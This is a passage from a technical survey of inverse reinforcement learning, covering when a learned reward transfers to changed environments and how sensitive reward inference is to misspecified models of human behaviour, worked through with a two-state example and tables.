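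Limited data are a more serious problem, because noisy demonstrators reveal more than optimal ones only if the observer can measure the noise. An observer who sees 100 choices in A, of which 71 are to go, would estimate the value gap at 0.9 but could not exclude anything from about 0.5 to 1.3. The problem is worse with more reliable demonstrators. At β = 10 the demonstrator would slip in A about once in 8,100 visits, so an observer who had watched a thousand visits would probably have seen no slips and could not tell this person from an optimal demonstrator. Although the full ranking of policies can in theory be recovered from the data at every finite β, it becomes harder to recover in practice as the demonstrator gets better at the task, and the observer is left with something close to the weaker result for optimal behaviour.

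*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that exactly computing the standard form EPIC uses to compare rewards requires every transition in the environment, which is feasible only in small environments.

Most work on finite samples estimates the entire set of rewards that fit the expert's behaviour and leaves the choice among them for later, as Metelli and colleagues proposed in 2021. In 2023 they extended Cao and colleagues' analysis to environments with constraints and to other kinds of regularisation, and studied how much data the problem requires. Most of this work let the learner explore the environment and query the expert at will. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) calls that unrealistic for most practical purposes and studies learners that have only a fixed set of recorded demonstrations.

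## Theorems on using a learned reward in a changed environment

The main reason to infer a reward, rather than just copy the behaviour, is that a reward can guide action in circumstances the demonstrator never faced. Economists know a version of this point as the Lucas critique of 1976, which holds that people's decision rules change when government policy changes, so a model of past behaviour will mispredict the effects of a new policy. Cao and colleagues conclude that many applications need the specific reward people face, because another reward that reproduces their present behaviour may predict their behaviour badly in a different environment.

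*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example from Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily. The tax has varied so little that past data cannot show how drivers would respond to a lower one. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated people's preferences under the high tax, then simulated alternative taxes. They found that combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on fuel would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

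Such predictions need a reward that is still right after the change, which the earlier guarantee for noisy demonstrators does not cover.

### Any change removes the guarantee

Skalse and Abate proved four theorems about using a learned reward in a changed environment (Theorems 52 to 55 of their paper). The first two apply when a behavioural model cannot distinguish rewards that differ by S'-redistribution, and the new transition function differs from the old one in at least one state. Perfect data then do not guarantee a reward with the right optimal policies in the new environment. For every policy the demonstrator might show, the set of rewards that fit the data also has a STARC diameter of 1 under the new dynamics, the largest possible. The same conclusions hold in the other two theorems, which cover potential shaping and a changed discount factor, provided that the agent's choice of action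 affects which state comes next, in at least one state. All four theorems apply to the optimality, Boltzmann-rational and maximal causal entropy models.

The two-state world shows what goes wrong with the discount factor. Take the original reward, which gives 1 for staying in B, and shape it at a discount factor of 0.9 with a potential of 200 in A and 0 in B. Staying in A now earns 0.9 × 200 − 200 = −20, going from A to B earns −200, staying in B earns 1 and going from B to A earns 180. At 0.9 a noisy demonstrator behaves identically under both rewards. Suppose an assistant then uses the shaped reward with a discount factor of 0.89. Starting in A, its two main options are worth:

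| Plan | Discount factor 0.9 | Discount factor 0.89 |
|---|---|---|
| Go to B and stay there | −191 | about −192 |
| Stay in A | −200 | about −182 |

The assistant now stays in A and leaves B if it starts there, the reverse of what the demonstrator wants in both states. The added potentials cancel at a discount factor of 0.9, but at 0.89 they leave a bonus of 0.01 × 200 = 2 for every step that ends in A, on top of the original reward, and this outweighs the 1 for staying in B.

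At a discount factor of 0.89, the shaped reward is about 0.83 from the original by the standard STARC distance. A large negative potential in A would produce an error in the other direction, and two rewards with huge potentials of opposite sign approach a distance of 1 apart. The policy reverses in both states only if the potential in A exceeds 100, or 1,000 if the discount factors differ by 0.001. The theorem covers arbitrarily small changes because it sets no limit on the size of the rewards.

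A change in the dynamics can do similar damage by causing steps that never happened in training. In the two-state world, an agent that chooses to stay in B never ends up in A, so the data don't constrain the reward for that step. The learned reward could therefore be −1,000 where the true reward is 0. If the environment changes so that staying in B fails 1% of the time, the learned reward for trying to stay averages 0.99 − 10 = −9.01. The assistant will then leave B and remain in A, although staying in B is still the best choice under the true reward, worth about 9.8 in total.

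The problem also arises for steps the observer has seen. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid on which an agent that tries to move right goes right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward gives 1 for all three outcomes. Another could give −1 for going directly right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If the rewards for the other directions follow the matching pattern, an observer can't tell the two rewards apart from any policy learned on the slippery grid. On a grid where moves always succeed, the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left.

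These are worst cases. An algorithm that gave unseen steps a reward of zero would have done well in the example with −1,000, but only by luck, because the demonstrations support both values equally.

### Restricting the allowed rewards

Skalse and Abate discuss improving the worst case by considering only some reward functions. This helps only if the true reward belongs to the restricted set and the algorithm always returns a member of it. If rewards may depend only on the state and action, no two differ by S'-redistribution alone, and the two theorems on changed dynamics no longer apply. If each reward function may reward only one kind of step, no two allowed functions differ by shaping, and the theorems on discounting no longer apply. This second restriction would have excluded the shaped reward above, because the original rewards only staying in B, but it is implausible for a person's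 preferences in general.

The guarantee can still fail where the theorems do not apply. The shaped reward with a potential of 200 in A can be written as a reward for states and actions, giving −20 for staying in A, −200 for moving to B, 1 for staying in B and 180 for moving to A. Suppose the discount factor is still 0.9 and attempts to stay in B again fail 1% of the time. Proper shaping would give the assistant 180 more whenever it slipped from B into A, to offset the low rewards there. A reward that ignores the next state gives 1 whether or not the assistant slips. The missing compensation averages 0.01 × 180 = 1.8 per attempt to stay, which exceeds the reward of 1, so the assistant leaves B. Shaping that depends on the next state would survive any change of dynamics at a fixed discount factor, because the potentials cancel along every path. A reward for states and actions lacks this protection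 because its shaping is averaged over next states under the old dynamics.

Rewards that depend only on the state are easier to identify. Cao and colleagues proved that, in deterministic environments under the causal entropy model, one policy identifies such a reward up to a constant exactly when all the states are linked. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either one in a single step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. The two-state world meets this condition because the agent can reach either state in one step from A.

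An observer can also partly test the restriction to state-only rewards. If rewards depended only on the state, an entropy-model demonstrator would favour moving to B equally strongly wherever they started. The demonstrator in the two-state world chooses the action that leads to B with odds of about 2 to 1 in A and more than 5 to 1 in B, so no state-only reward fits. A good fit would be weaker evidence, because rewards that depend on actions can fit the same policy.

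### Learning from several environments

Another approach is to collect more informative data, such as behaviour from two environments or under two discount factors, as in Cao and colleagues' identification result. Their result requires the two to differ enough, which is awkward to verify directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned this condition into a calculation in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

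Two demonstrators with the same reward but different environments give two formulas for the reward of each action, and setting the formulas equal gives a system of linear equations. With n states, the system has 2n unknowns, one value per state for each demonstrator. Rolland and colleagues proved that the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the system's matrix has rank 2n − 1. This rank leaves only one combination of the unknowns free, the added constant, which no behaviour can reveal. The matrix depends only on the transition probabilities and discount factors, so a practitioner who knows them could check the condition before collecting any demonstrations.

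A yes-or-no answer can mislead when the transition probabilities are estimates, because a tiny error can change a matrix's rank. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a margin based on the second-smallest singular value, which measures how strongly the equations constrain the least certain combination of unknowns, apart from the constant. In the two-state world, this value is about 0.33 for discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, but 0.0075 for 0.9 and 0.89. The margin guarantees that the condition holds only if the error in the estimated transition matrices is below about 0.18 in the first case and 0.004 in the second. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, the second case needs nearly 2,000 times as much data.

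Rolland and colleagues ran experiments on a grid with 100 states, where the agent's moves were sometimes random. They could recover the reward up to a constant by observing experts at randomness levels of 0.2 and 0.4, or by observing experts with two different discount factors on the same grid.

Some rewards stay ambiguous however many experts one observes, and this happens whenever the state includes an exogenous variable, one the agent cannot affect, such as the weather. Someone may love sunny days, but their choices do not affect how many they get, so adding 10 to the reward in every sunny state would not change their behaviour. Exogenous variables are common in economics, where firms face demand and prices they do not control.

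This ambiguity is often harmless, because an agent that cannot affect the weather in the new environment doesn't need to know how rewarding sunshine is. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward that fits the first two experts works in a particular third environment if and only if observing an expert there would reveal nothing more about the reward. They tested this on a 400-state grid with exogenous wind. After four experts with different wind patterns, further experts added no information, and the learned reward gave optimal policies under other patterns even though it did not match the true reward. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, two levels of productivity volatility (0.02 and 0.04) were enough for transfer to a level of 0.6. The guarantee would no longer hold if the agent gained control of the exogenous variable, as when an assistant could help someone move to a sunnier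 city.

When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the firm's reward in the investment model was a weighted sum of three known quantities (its output, its remaining capital and its investment), they could recover the weights exactly. Economists have theoretical grounds for choosing those quantities, but nobody has a comparable list for everything a person cares about.

The calculation also assumes that the demonstrators share one reward and act according to the entropy model, and it cannot check either assumption. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that people do not follow this idealised model, and extend their results to a wider family of regularised agents. They also suggest observing one person as the environment changes, which would avoid comparing different people but still require that person's preferences to stay fixed.

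### Limited demonstrations

The rank condition assumes that the observer knows each expert's policy exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) showed that the condition is not enough when the observer has only a finite number of demonstrations. In the paper's example, the true reward is 1 in one of two states and 0 in the other. In the first environment, actions have no effect on the next state, so the expert acts at random and any state-only reward fits. In the second, one action in one state has a slight effect on the next state, of size β. The rank condition holds for every β above zero, but when β is small, the negative of the true reward fits both experts almost perfectly. An agent that uses this reversed reward in a third environment, where actions matter much more, loses about 4.81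 in total discounted reward, counting entropy as part of the reward.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no condition with principal angles. In each environment, the reward changes that don't affect behaviour form a subspace of the space of all rewards. Observing one expert in each of two environments rules out every change that isn't in both subspaces. If the angles between the subspaces are wide, a reward that nearly fits both experts must be close to the true one, apart from a constant, but if the angles are narrow, it can be far from the true one. Their main theorem is that with two sufficiently different environments, and a close enough fit to both experts, the learned reward is nearly optimal under any transition function. With a single expert, transfer is guaranteed only for small changes in the transition function.

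This last result appears to conflict with Skalse and Abate's theorem that any change at all allows the worst case, because the two results cover different rewards and measure harm differently. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider a bounded set of rewards that depend only on the state and action, and they measure lost reward in absolute terms, whereas STARC distance ignores scale.

The discount example shows why both matter. If every reward had to lie between −10 and 10, the potentials of A and B could differ by at most about 10.5. The mismatch at 0.89 would then add only about 0.1 for each arrival in A, too little to outweigh the reward of 1 for staying in B. If staying in B were worth only 0.05, the same mismatch could still reverse the policy. The error would be large under STARC, but the assistant would lose less than 0.5 in total. Limiting the size of rewards therefore protects against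 the mismatch when the stakes are large compared with the limit, but does little when the person's preferences are weak.

The bounds also require that every policy visit every state with at least some minimum frequency, and that the expert take every action at least some of the time. Designers can meet the first condition in a simulator by varying the starting state, but in ordinary life a person will never visit many of the possible states.

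### Moving to one known environment

In much applied work, researchers have demonstrations from one environment and want to plan for a single target environment. For example, they might record drivers on a test track to build a car that can handle city streets. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) study how to make the best use of such data in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The obvious method estimates the reward from the demonstrations and then plans in the target environment as though the estimate were exact, so errors in the estimate carry over directly into the plan. Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations for both environments together, which cancels the direct effect of small errors in the first. Both methods would give the same answer with unlimited data. Tests on a sepsis treatment simulator agreed with the predicted advantage of the joint method.

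Neither method resolves the ambiguity in the reward. Hao and colleagues select one reward by fixing an anchor, which generalises the earlier assumption that some known policy earns zero in every state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) describes the classical econometric assumption that the analyst knows the reward for one anchor action in every state. In the two-state world, an analyst who wrongly set the reward for leaving to −200 in A and 180 in B would recover the shaped reward and, at a discount factor of 0.89, get the reversed policy. More demonstrations would increase the analyst's confidence in the shaped reward without correcting the error.

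The joint method's guarantee also requires demonstrations that cover the states and actions that matter in the target environment, although the dynamics there may be new.

### Choosing which environments to observe

Because demonstrations from different environments are so useful, an observer may want to choose the environments. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) showed that an observer who can impose any dynamics on a fixed set of states and actions can recover the reward as fully as theory allows, with a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically. In the more realistic case where the observer must choose from a fixed menu of environments, picking the most informative one at each turn is close to the best strategy.

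*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) added guarantees on how many demonstrations this takes. Its algorithm first cycles through the available environments until it has a reliable rough estimate of the reward. It then measures how sensitive the best policy in each environment is to the parts of the reward that remain uncertain, and requests the next demonstration in the environment where that sensitivity is greatest. After n rounds, the reward lost in the worst of the available environments falls roughly as 1/n, regardless of how many environments there are. The same rate applies to other environments, but some error may remain permanently if none of the available environments reveals the relevant part of the reward. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than its competitors to learn an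 equally transferable reward.

This suits a robotics laboratory, which can easily change an object's mass or friction but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. The theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the observer knows how noisy the expert is. Villin and colleagues show that a wrong noise level, or another departure from the model, adds an error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal. The length of the first phase needed for the guarantee depends on the unknown true reward, though one can calculate a looser bound without knowing it. In the experiments, a first phase much shorter than even the tighter bound worked well.

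### Rewards in strategic games

An environment can also change because other people in it act differently. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) considers a leader who commits to a policy and a follower who responds to it, such as rangers who set patrols and a poacher who decides where to hunt. The leader wants to infer the follower's reward and use it to choose a better policy, but the new policy will change the follower's behaviour.

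Suppose rangers spend half their time patrolling the north of a park and half patrolling the south. One poacher earns 1 for hunting where there are no rangers and 0 otherwise. Another earns 0.5 wherever they hunt and doesn't care about rangers. Under this patrol, both regions are worth 0.5 on average to both poachers, so each chooses at random, and observing their choices can't distinguish them. If the rangers moved permanently to the north, the first poacher would mostly hunt in the south, while the second would still hunt in both regions. Observing a poacher under another fixed patrol would not, in general, identify their reward, because their choices reveal only the average advantage of one region over the other under that patrol, and many rewards give the same average.

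Bergerault and colleagues proved that this failure is unavoidable in some games. Whatever fixed policy the leader uses while observing, no algorithm can guarantee a loss below a certain positive amount with probability above one half, even with infinite data. They instead have the leader vary its policy, choosing each one partly for what the response will reveal. The leader's loss then falls roughly as 1/√K after K interactions. They proved that no method can beat this rate in the hardest games, so halving the loss can take four times as many interactions. They tested the approach on synthetic games and a simulated wildlife reserve, where active exploration improved both the inferred reward and the resulting patrols.

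As in the work on choosing environments, the follower's reward must be a weighted sum of known features, and the follower must be noisily optimal. The follower must also respond to each policy as it stands, without trying to influence later ones. A poacher who realised that the rangers were experimenting might avoid the herd for a season to draw the patrols elsewhere, and rangers using this model would treat that as evidence of what the poacher wants.

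## Theorems on wrong models of human behaviour

Demonstrators may depart from the assumed model of their behaviour on purpose, like a poacher who avoids the herd to mislead rangers, or unintentionally, because people tire, follow habits, misjudge their surroundings and put things off. The guarantees so far assume that the behavioural model is correct, so they don't show how wrong it can be before the inferred reward is wrong too. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) identifies which errors the three standard models can tolerate. In 2024, Skalse and Abate added a measure of how much damage the other errors can do.

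### What it means to tolerate a wrong model

The definition involves two behavioural models. Write f(R) for the policy that the algorithm expects from a demonstrator with reward R, and g(R) for the policy that this demonstrator really follows. If the true reward is R\*, the algorithm observes g(R\*) and returns some reward R_H that explains it under the assumed model. The assumed model is robust to misspecification with g if every reward that the algorithm could return is equivalent to the true one:

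$$f(R_H) = g(R^*) \;\Longrightarrow\; R_H \equiv R^*$$

"Equivalent" can mean that the two rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. The implication has to hold for every possible true reward, assuming the algorithm has unlimited data.

The definition has three further conditions. The two models must differ, since otherwise there is no error to tolerate. The real demonstrator must never show a policy that the assumed model rules out, because algorithms would vary in how they handle such data. The assumed model must also give equivalent rewards when it is correct. Without this last condition, a model could satisfy the definition by luck, if the real demonstrator never produced the data from which the model gives wrong rewards.

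The 2024 version replaces equivalence with a distance. A model is ε-robust if the learned reward is always within ε of the true one. Skalse and Abate mostly use the standard STARC distance.

The equivalence version relies mainly on one lemma. If the assumed model is good enough when correct, it tolerates an error exactly when the real demonstrator always acts as the model predicts for someone with a reward equivalent to the demonstrator's own. The algorithm then attributes that equivalent reward to the demonstrator, which does no harm. To find every error that a model can tolerate, one lists the changes to a reward that preserve equivalence and works out what the model predicts after each change.

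### Errors that noisy models absorb

Suppose the algorithm assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with reliability β, but the demonstrator's real reliability is β′. The algorithm infers the gap in value between two actions by dividing their log odds by β, when it should divide by β′. It therefore scales every gap, and the whole reward, by β′/β, which does not change the ranking of policies.

Skalse and Abate proved that a wrong assumption about how reliably the person chooses is the only error under which a Boltzmann-based algorithm is certain to recover the full ranking. The person's real reliability may depend on the reward in any way, so they may choose more carefully when more is at stake overall. But within one problem, they must be equally reliable in every state.

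Recovering only the optimal policies is much easier. A Boltzmann-based algorithm does so whenever the demonstrator takes every action with positive probability, takes the best action most often, and takes actions that tie for best equally often. The probabilities can otherwise differ from those in the Boltzmann model. If the demonstrator favours one of the tied actions out of habit, the algorithm wrongly infers a preference for it. Someone who likes tea and coffee equally but usually drinks coffee would fail this condition, although an assistant that always served them coffee would leave them no worse off.

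The table compares these cases in the two-state world, where staying in B earns 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. The algorithm always assumes β = 1. The inferred gap in A is how much better going looks than staying, and in B it is how much better staying looks than going. The true gaps are 0.9 in A and 1.9 in B.

| Real demonstrator | Goes from A | Stays in B | Inferred gap in A | Inferred gap in B | STARC distance from true reward |
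|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 71% | 87% | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Boltzmann, β = 2 | 86% | 98% | 1.8 | 3.8 | 0 |
| Causal entropy, α = 1 | 67% | 84% | 0.69 | 1.69 | 0.06 |
| Boltzmann, β = 1 in A and 2 in B | 71% | 98% | 0.9 | 3.8 | 0.23 |
| Takes the better action 60% of the time | 60% | 60% | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Usually delays leaving A | 40% | 87% | −0.41 | 1.9 | 0.44 |

In every row but the last, the algorithm learns the optimal policy, which is to go to B and stay there. When the demonstrator is right 60% of the time everywhere, the algorithm learns a scaled-down version of the arrival reward described earlier. This reward ranks some of the other policies wrongly.

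The last row is closer to the biases that psychologists study. Procrastination makes the wrong action more likely than the right one, as when Alice left her paper until the final day. The guarantee for optimal policies then no longer holds, and the algorithm infers that the demonstrator likes being in A. So the Boltzmann model works well when people are erratic in unexpected ways, but badly when their mistakes are systematic.

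Confusing the two noisy models did little damage in the table, but it can produce the wrong optimal policy in other cases. Suppose a person chooses between two rooms. In the first, both actions earn 1. In the second, one action earns 1.2 and the other earns nothing. A causal entropy demonstrator with α = 1 enters the first room about 55% of the time, because they can act at random there without losing anything. A Boltzmann-based algorithm would infer that the first room is better, even though the second is worth more to anyone who picks the right action there.

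When the inferred reward must rank all policies correctly, the maximal causal entropy model tolerates as little error as the Boltzmann model. An algorithm that assumes it can have the wrong weight α on entropy, since this again only rescales the reward, but it tolerates no other error. In the two-state world, an entropy-based algorithm with α = 1 that observes a Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 1 infers a reward 0.04 from the true one. This is a failure under the strict definition, though probably few users would mind it. When only the optimal policies must be correct, Skalse and Abate found no intuitive description of the errors the entropy model tolerates, and placed its robustness between those of the other two standard models.

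Other noisy models should tolerate errors of scale in a similar way. A model is continuous if small changes in the reward's values change the policy only slightly. Skalse and Abate proved that a continuous model whose policies never depend on the scale of the reward must predict the same behaviour for every reward. As any reward shrinks towards zero, the policy stays the same, so by continuity it must equal the policy for the zero reward. A useful continuous model must therefore predict different policies for some rewards that differ only in scale, and an error that only changes the scale will not change the ranking.

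The 2024 version also describes which demonstrators lead to small errors. For both noisy models, the learned reward is within ε of the truth exactly when the demonstrator always acts as the model predicts for someone whose reward is within ε of the demonstrator's own. A distance of 0.1 corresponds to changing the reward by about 20% of its length, after removing the parts that affect no choice and allowing for rescaling. Skalse and Abate concede that the full statement is opaque. A psychologist would find it hard to use when judging a particular bias, because they would first have to work out which other reward would lead the model to predict the biased behaviour.

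### Why the optimality model tolerates nothing

An algorithm that assumes an optimal demonstrator cannot tolerate any error. Under the Boltzmann model, many policies imply the same best action, because going from A 51% of the time and going 99% of the time both imply that going is better. The real demonstrator can follow any of these policies, and the algorithm will still infer the correct optimal action.

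The optimality model leaves no such room for error. In the formal version, the algorithm observes the set of actions the demonstrator takes in each state and treats all of them as optimal. Each possible collection of optimal actions corresponds to exactly one class of rewards with the same optimal policies. If the real demonstrator's actions differ from those the model predicts, the algorithm therefore always infers a reward from the wrong class. For example, a person who wants to be in B but sometimes wanders back to A would seem indifferent between staying in B and leaving.

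The model also fails the definition in the two-state world when a small distance ε is allowed. Optimal behaviour there fits rewards at least 0.30 apart, so the model fails for every ε below 0.30, whatever the real demonstrator does.

### A wrong discount factor or transition function

Behavioural models also include assumptions about how steeply the demonstrator discounts future rewards and how they expect their actions to turn out, because the algorithm uses both to calculate long-run values. Skalse and Abate proved that none of the standard models tolerates any error in the discount factor or the transition function, even if the user only wants the optimal policies. The result for the discount factor again assumes that actions affect what happens next in at least one state.

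Skalse and Abate proved in 2024 that a nearly correct discount factor or transition function does not guarantee a nearly correct reward. In 2023 they had presumed that it would, and had left this case for later work. However small the error in either quantity, none of the standard models is ε-robust to it for any ε below 0.5. This holds whichever discount factor or transition function one uses to compare the rewards. A distance of 0.5 is large, slightly more than the 0.46 between the two rewards in the earlier example with three actions.

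The proof reuses the previous section's theorems on changed environments, which show that a policy produced under one discount factor fits rewards that are almost 1 apart when compared under any other. If the assumed and real discount factors differ, the one used for the comparison can match at most one of them, so any model it does not match introduces ambiguity.

Suppose the demonstrator really discounts at 0.9, the algorithm assumes 0.89, and we compare rewards at 0.9. The assumed model is now the source of the ambiguity. Here are the rewards the algorithm would infer from a Boltzmann demonstrator with the original reward, for two different guesses about the values of the states:

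| Step | Guess: A and B are both worth 0 | Guess: A is worth 200 and B is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Go from A to B | 0 | 200 |
| Stay in A | −0.9 | 21.1 |
| Stay in B | 0 | 0 |
| Go from B to A | −1.9 | −179.9 |

Both rewards explain the demonstrator's behaviour perfectly at a discount factor of 0.89. At 0.9, the reward in the first column still ranks every policy correctly. But under the reward in the second column, staying in A forever is worth 211 and going to B is worth 200, so an assistant would stay in A, and would leave B if it started there. The second reward is at a distance of about 0.83 from the true one.

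The rewards can also be compared at 0.89, as an assistant would do if it relied on the algorithm's assumption. The assumed model then matches the comparison, so the ambiguity comes from the demonstrator. Suppose two people both discount at 0.9, one with the original reward and the other with the shaped reward from the previous section, with a potential of 200 in A. They behave identically, but at 0.89 their rewards are about 0.83 apart. The algorithm gives the same answer for both, so by the triangle inequality its answer is at least 0.41 from the true reward of one of them. Larger potentials can bring the distance between the two rewards arbitrarily close to 1, which gives the bound of 0.5. This argument cannot give a bound of 1, because a learned reward might lie halfway between the two.

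The error is less worrying when the comparison uses the demonstrator's own discount factor, because a Boltzmann-based algorithm can then avoid it by always assigning every state a value of 0. The algorithm then computes the reward directly from the observed choices, without using the assumed discount factor or transition function. This still counts as a failure under the definition, because the same algorithm would err on a demonstrator who did discount at 0.89 if the comparison were still made at 0.9.

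The safe guess also has a drawback, because optimising it amounts to imitation, which inferring a reward was meant to improve on. It gives a reward of 0 to the demonstrator's most frequent action in each state and a negative reward to the others, so the best policy in this or any other environment is to copy that action.

False beliefs, such as those of the person who walks to a closed café, can count as errors in the transition function. The 2023 theorem covers such errors, even when the demonstrator is wrong about only one state. A more detailed psychological model does not necessarily help. Any model that computes behaviour from the optimal long-run values of actions, however elaborately, is vulnerable to these errors, because S'-redistribution never changes those values.

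Skalse and Abate found the sensitivity to the discount factor the more surprising of the two. Reinforcement learning researchers usually choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and it can be hard to infer from a policy. Inferring it for a person is even harder, since it is doubtful that any single discount factor describes them.

### Small changes in behaviour

The demonstrator's policy can also differ slightly from the predicted one for no systematic reason. An observer with limited data sees only approximate frequencies, and a weak habit can shift a person's choices by a fraction of a percentage point. Skalse and Abate asked whether such small differences lead only to small errors in the inferred reward.

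They call a model ε-robust to δ-perturbation if the learned reward is within ε of the truth for every demonstrator whose policies are always within δ of the predicted ones. They prove that a model has this property exactly when any two rewards more than ε apart produce policies more than δ apart. The condition is necessary because, if two rewards more than ε apart produced policies within δ of each other, a real demonstrator might follow the first policy when the model predicts the second, and vice versa. Their behaviour would stay within δ of the prediction, but the algorithm would mistake each reward for the other.

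Under the standard STARC distance, no continuous model passes this test for any ε below 1 and any δ above 0. Both noisy models are continuous. One state and three actions are enough to show the problem, with a Boltzmann demonstrator at β = 1:

| Reward for the three actions | First action | Second action | Third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.01, 0, 0) | 33.6% | 33.2% | 33.2% |
| (−0.01, 0, 0) | 33.1% | 33.4% | 33.4% |
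| (1, 0, 0) | 57.6% | 21.2% | 21.2% |
| (−1, 0, 0) | 15.5% | 42.2% | 42.2% |

The rewards in the first two rows rank all policies in opposite orders, so their STARC distance is 1. Yet the two demonstrators choose the first action at nearly the same rate, 33.6% and 33.1% of the time. If someone with the reward (0.01, 0, 0) had a slight habit of skipping the first item on a list, the algorithm could infer that they like the first action least. Sampling error could have the same effect, since an observer would need roughly 180,000 choices before the midpoint between the two frequencies was two standard errors from each.

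The general proof uses the same construction. It starts with any reward that distinguishes between policies, and its negative, and shrinks both towards zero. The policies that the model assigns to them converge because the model is continuous, but the STARC distance between the rewards remains 1, since that distance ignores scale. The two small rewards are only 0.02 apart in straight-line distance, which is one reason the theorem does not contradict Hong and colleagues, who bounded that distance in proportion to the error in the model.

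Behaviour reveals the size of a reward only in combination with the demonstrator's reliability, so the example matters even though little is at stake in it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best and worst policies under (0.01, 0, 0) differ by only 0.1 in total reward, compared with 10 under (1, 0, 0). But someone with the reward (1, 0, 0) and β = 0.01 would also choose the first action 33.6% of the time. A person choosing between pension funds they don't understand might behave like this, with a great deal to gain from the right choice and almost no ability to make it. The danger is in nearly random behaviour, because it may or may not mean that the person doesn't care.

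Skalse and Abate proved that requiring every reward to have a minimum length, or the same length, does not exclude such cases. Shaping can lengthen a reward without affecting behaviour, and with one state this just means adding a constant. The rewards (5.01, 5, 5) and (4.99, 5, 5) are both long, and they produce the same policies as those in the first two rows of the table.

A lower bound on the length of the reward after removing its inert part would exclude these pairs, but an upper bound would be needed as well. At β = 100, demonstrators with the rewards (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0.9, 0) both choose the first action more than 99.99% of the time, although the rewards are 0.46 apart. Differences between the inferior actions are hard to infer from almost perfect behaviour, much as the best action is hard to infer from almost random behaviour. With both bounds, a small enough perturbation would cause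 only a small error in the finite setting of these theorems. How small it has to be depends on the bounds and the environment.

### How far the negative results reach

All of these theorems describe the worst case. For the perturbation theorem, that case may require unusual rewards, since the proof needs preferences that are weak relative to the noise in behaviour. The results on discount factors and transition functions also cover ordinary rewards, because for every true reward, a distant reward fits the same behaviour. The algorithm could return that distant reward, so assumptions about the true reward alone can't rule out a large error.

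Knowing how the algorithm chooses among the rewards that fit doesn't generally help either. Skalse and Abate showed that under the equivalence version of the definition, the choice rule doesn't affect which errors a model tolerates. Under the distance version, a rule that picked a reward in the middle of the set could at best halve the worst error caused by ambiguity. The equivalence result, however, depends on requiring the algorithm to succeed under its assumed model too, as the example of guessing zero for every state showed.

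Restricting the true reward and the learned reward together can change which errors a model tolerates. Skalse and Abate proved that a model which tolerates an error over all rewards also tolerates it over any smaller set, unless the restriction makes the error disappear. The negative results may not carry over, because the previous section's two restrictions, to rewards for states and actions or to rewards for a single kind of step, can also remove the counterexamples here.

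Skalse and Abate say that when the reward comes on a single step, the discount factor has no effect on which policies are optimal. That is true in a world without chance, where the best plan is to reach the rewarded step as soon as possible, but it can fail when outcomes are random. Suppose the only reward is 1 for opening a certain door. A risky route reaches the door in one step half the time and otherwise leads to a dead end, while a safe route always takes five steps. At a discount factor of 0.9, the safe route is better, worth 0.59 against 0.45. At 0.8, the risky route is better, worth 0.40 against 0.33.

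Even within a restricted set, the Boltzmann model recovers the full ranking only if the error has the same effect as a change in reliability. Suppose a demonstrator with the original reward discounts at 0.89 while the algorithm assumes 0.9. The demonstrator's value gaps are 0.89 and 1.89, a ratio of 0.471, but the ratio under the algorithm's assumption is 0.474. No value of β reconciles the two ratios, so the strict test fails even if the algorithm considers only positive multiples of the original reward.

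In practice such an algorithm would do no harm, because it would pick the multiple that fitted best, and every positive multiple ranks all policies correctly. The definition leaves this case out because it excludes any data that is impossible under the assumed model, while working algorithms routinely return the closest fit. The theorems are therefore better at showing where a guarantee is missing than at predicting how an algorithm with a strong and correct restriction on rewards will behave. However, restricting rewards to multiples of the true reward assumes nearly everything the algorithm was supposed to learn.

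A softer approach is to specify which rewards are likely. Suppose the true reward has a 95% probability of belonging to some set, such as rewards that are zero on most steps, and the algorithm returns a member of that set whenever one fits. If the model tolerates an error within the set, the learned reward is good enough with at least 95% probability. Skalse and Abate describe this extension but leave specific results to future work, so their theorems do not yet show how often a slightly wrong discount factor would cause serious harm under a realistic distribution of human preferences.

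## Conditions under which small modelling errors stay small

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, concluded that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan were more hopeful in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022). They too found that a small bias can ruin the inference, but they also proved that, under an assumption about the behavioural model, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. Where that assumption holds, a more accurate model of human behaviour gives a tighter bound on the reward error.

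### Two measures of error

Hong and colleagues describe a reward by parameters θ, such as the value of reaching a goal. The demonstrator has true parameters θ\* and follows a policy π. For each θ, the assumed model predicts a policy π̃, and the algorithm picks the parameters θ̂ under which the observed actions are most probable.

The error in the model is the divergence between what the demonstrator does and what the model predicts for someone with their true reward, averaged over the states they visit:

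$$D = \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\tilde\pi(a\mid s;\theta^*)}\Big]$$

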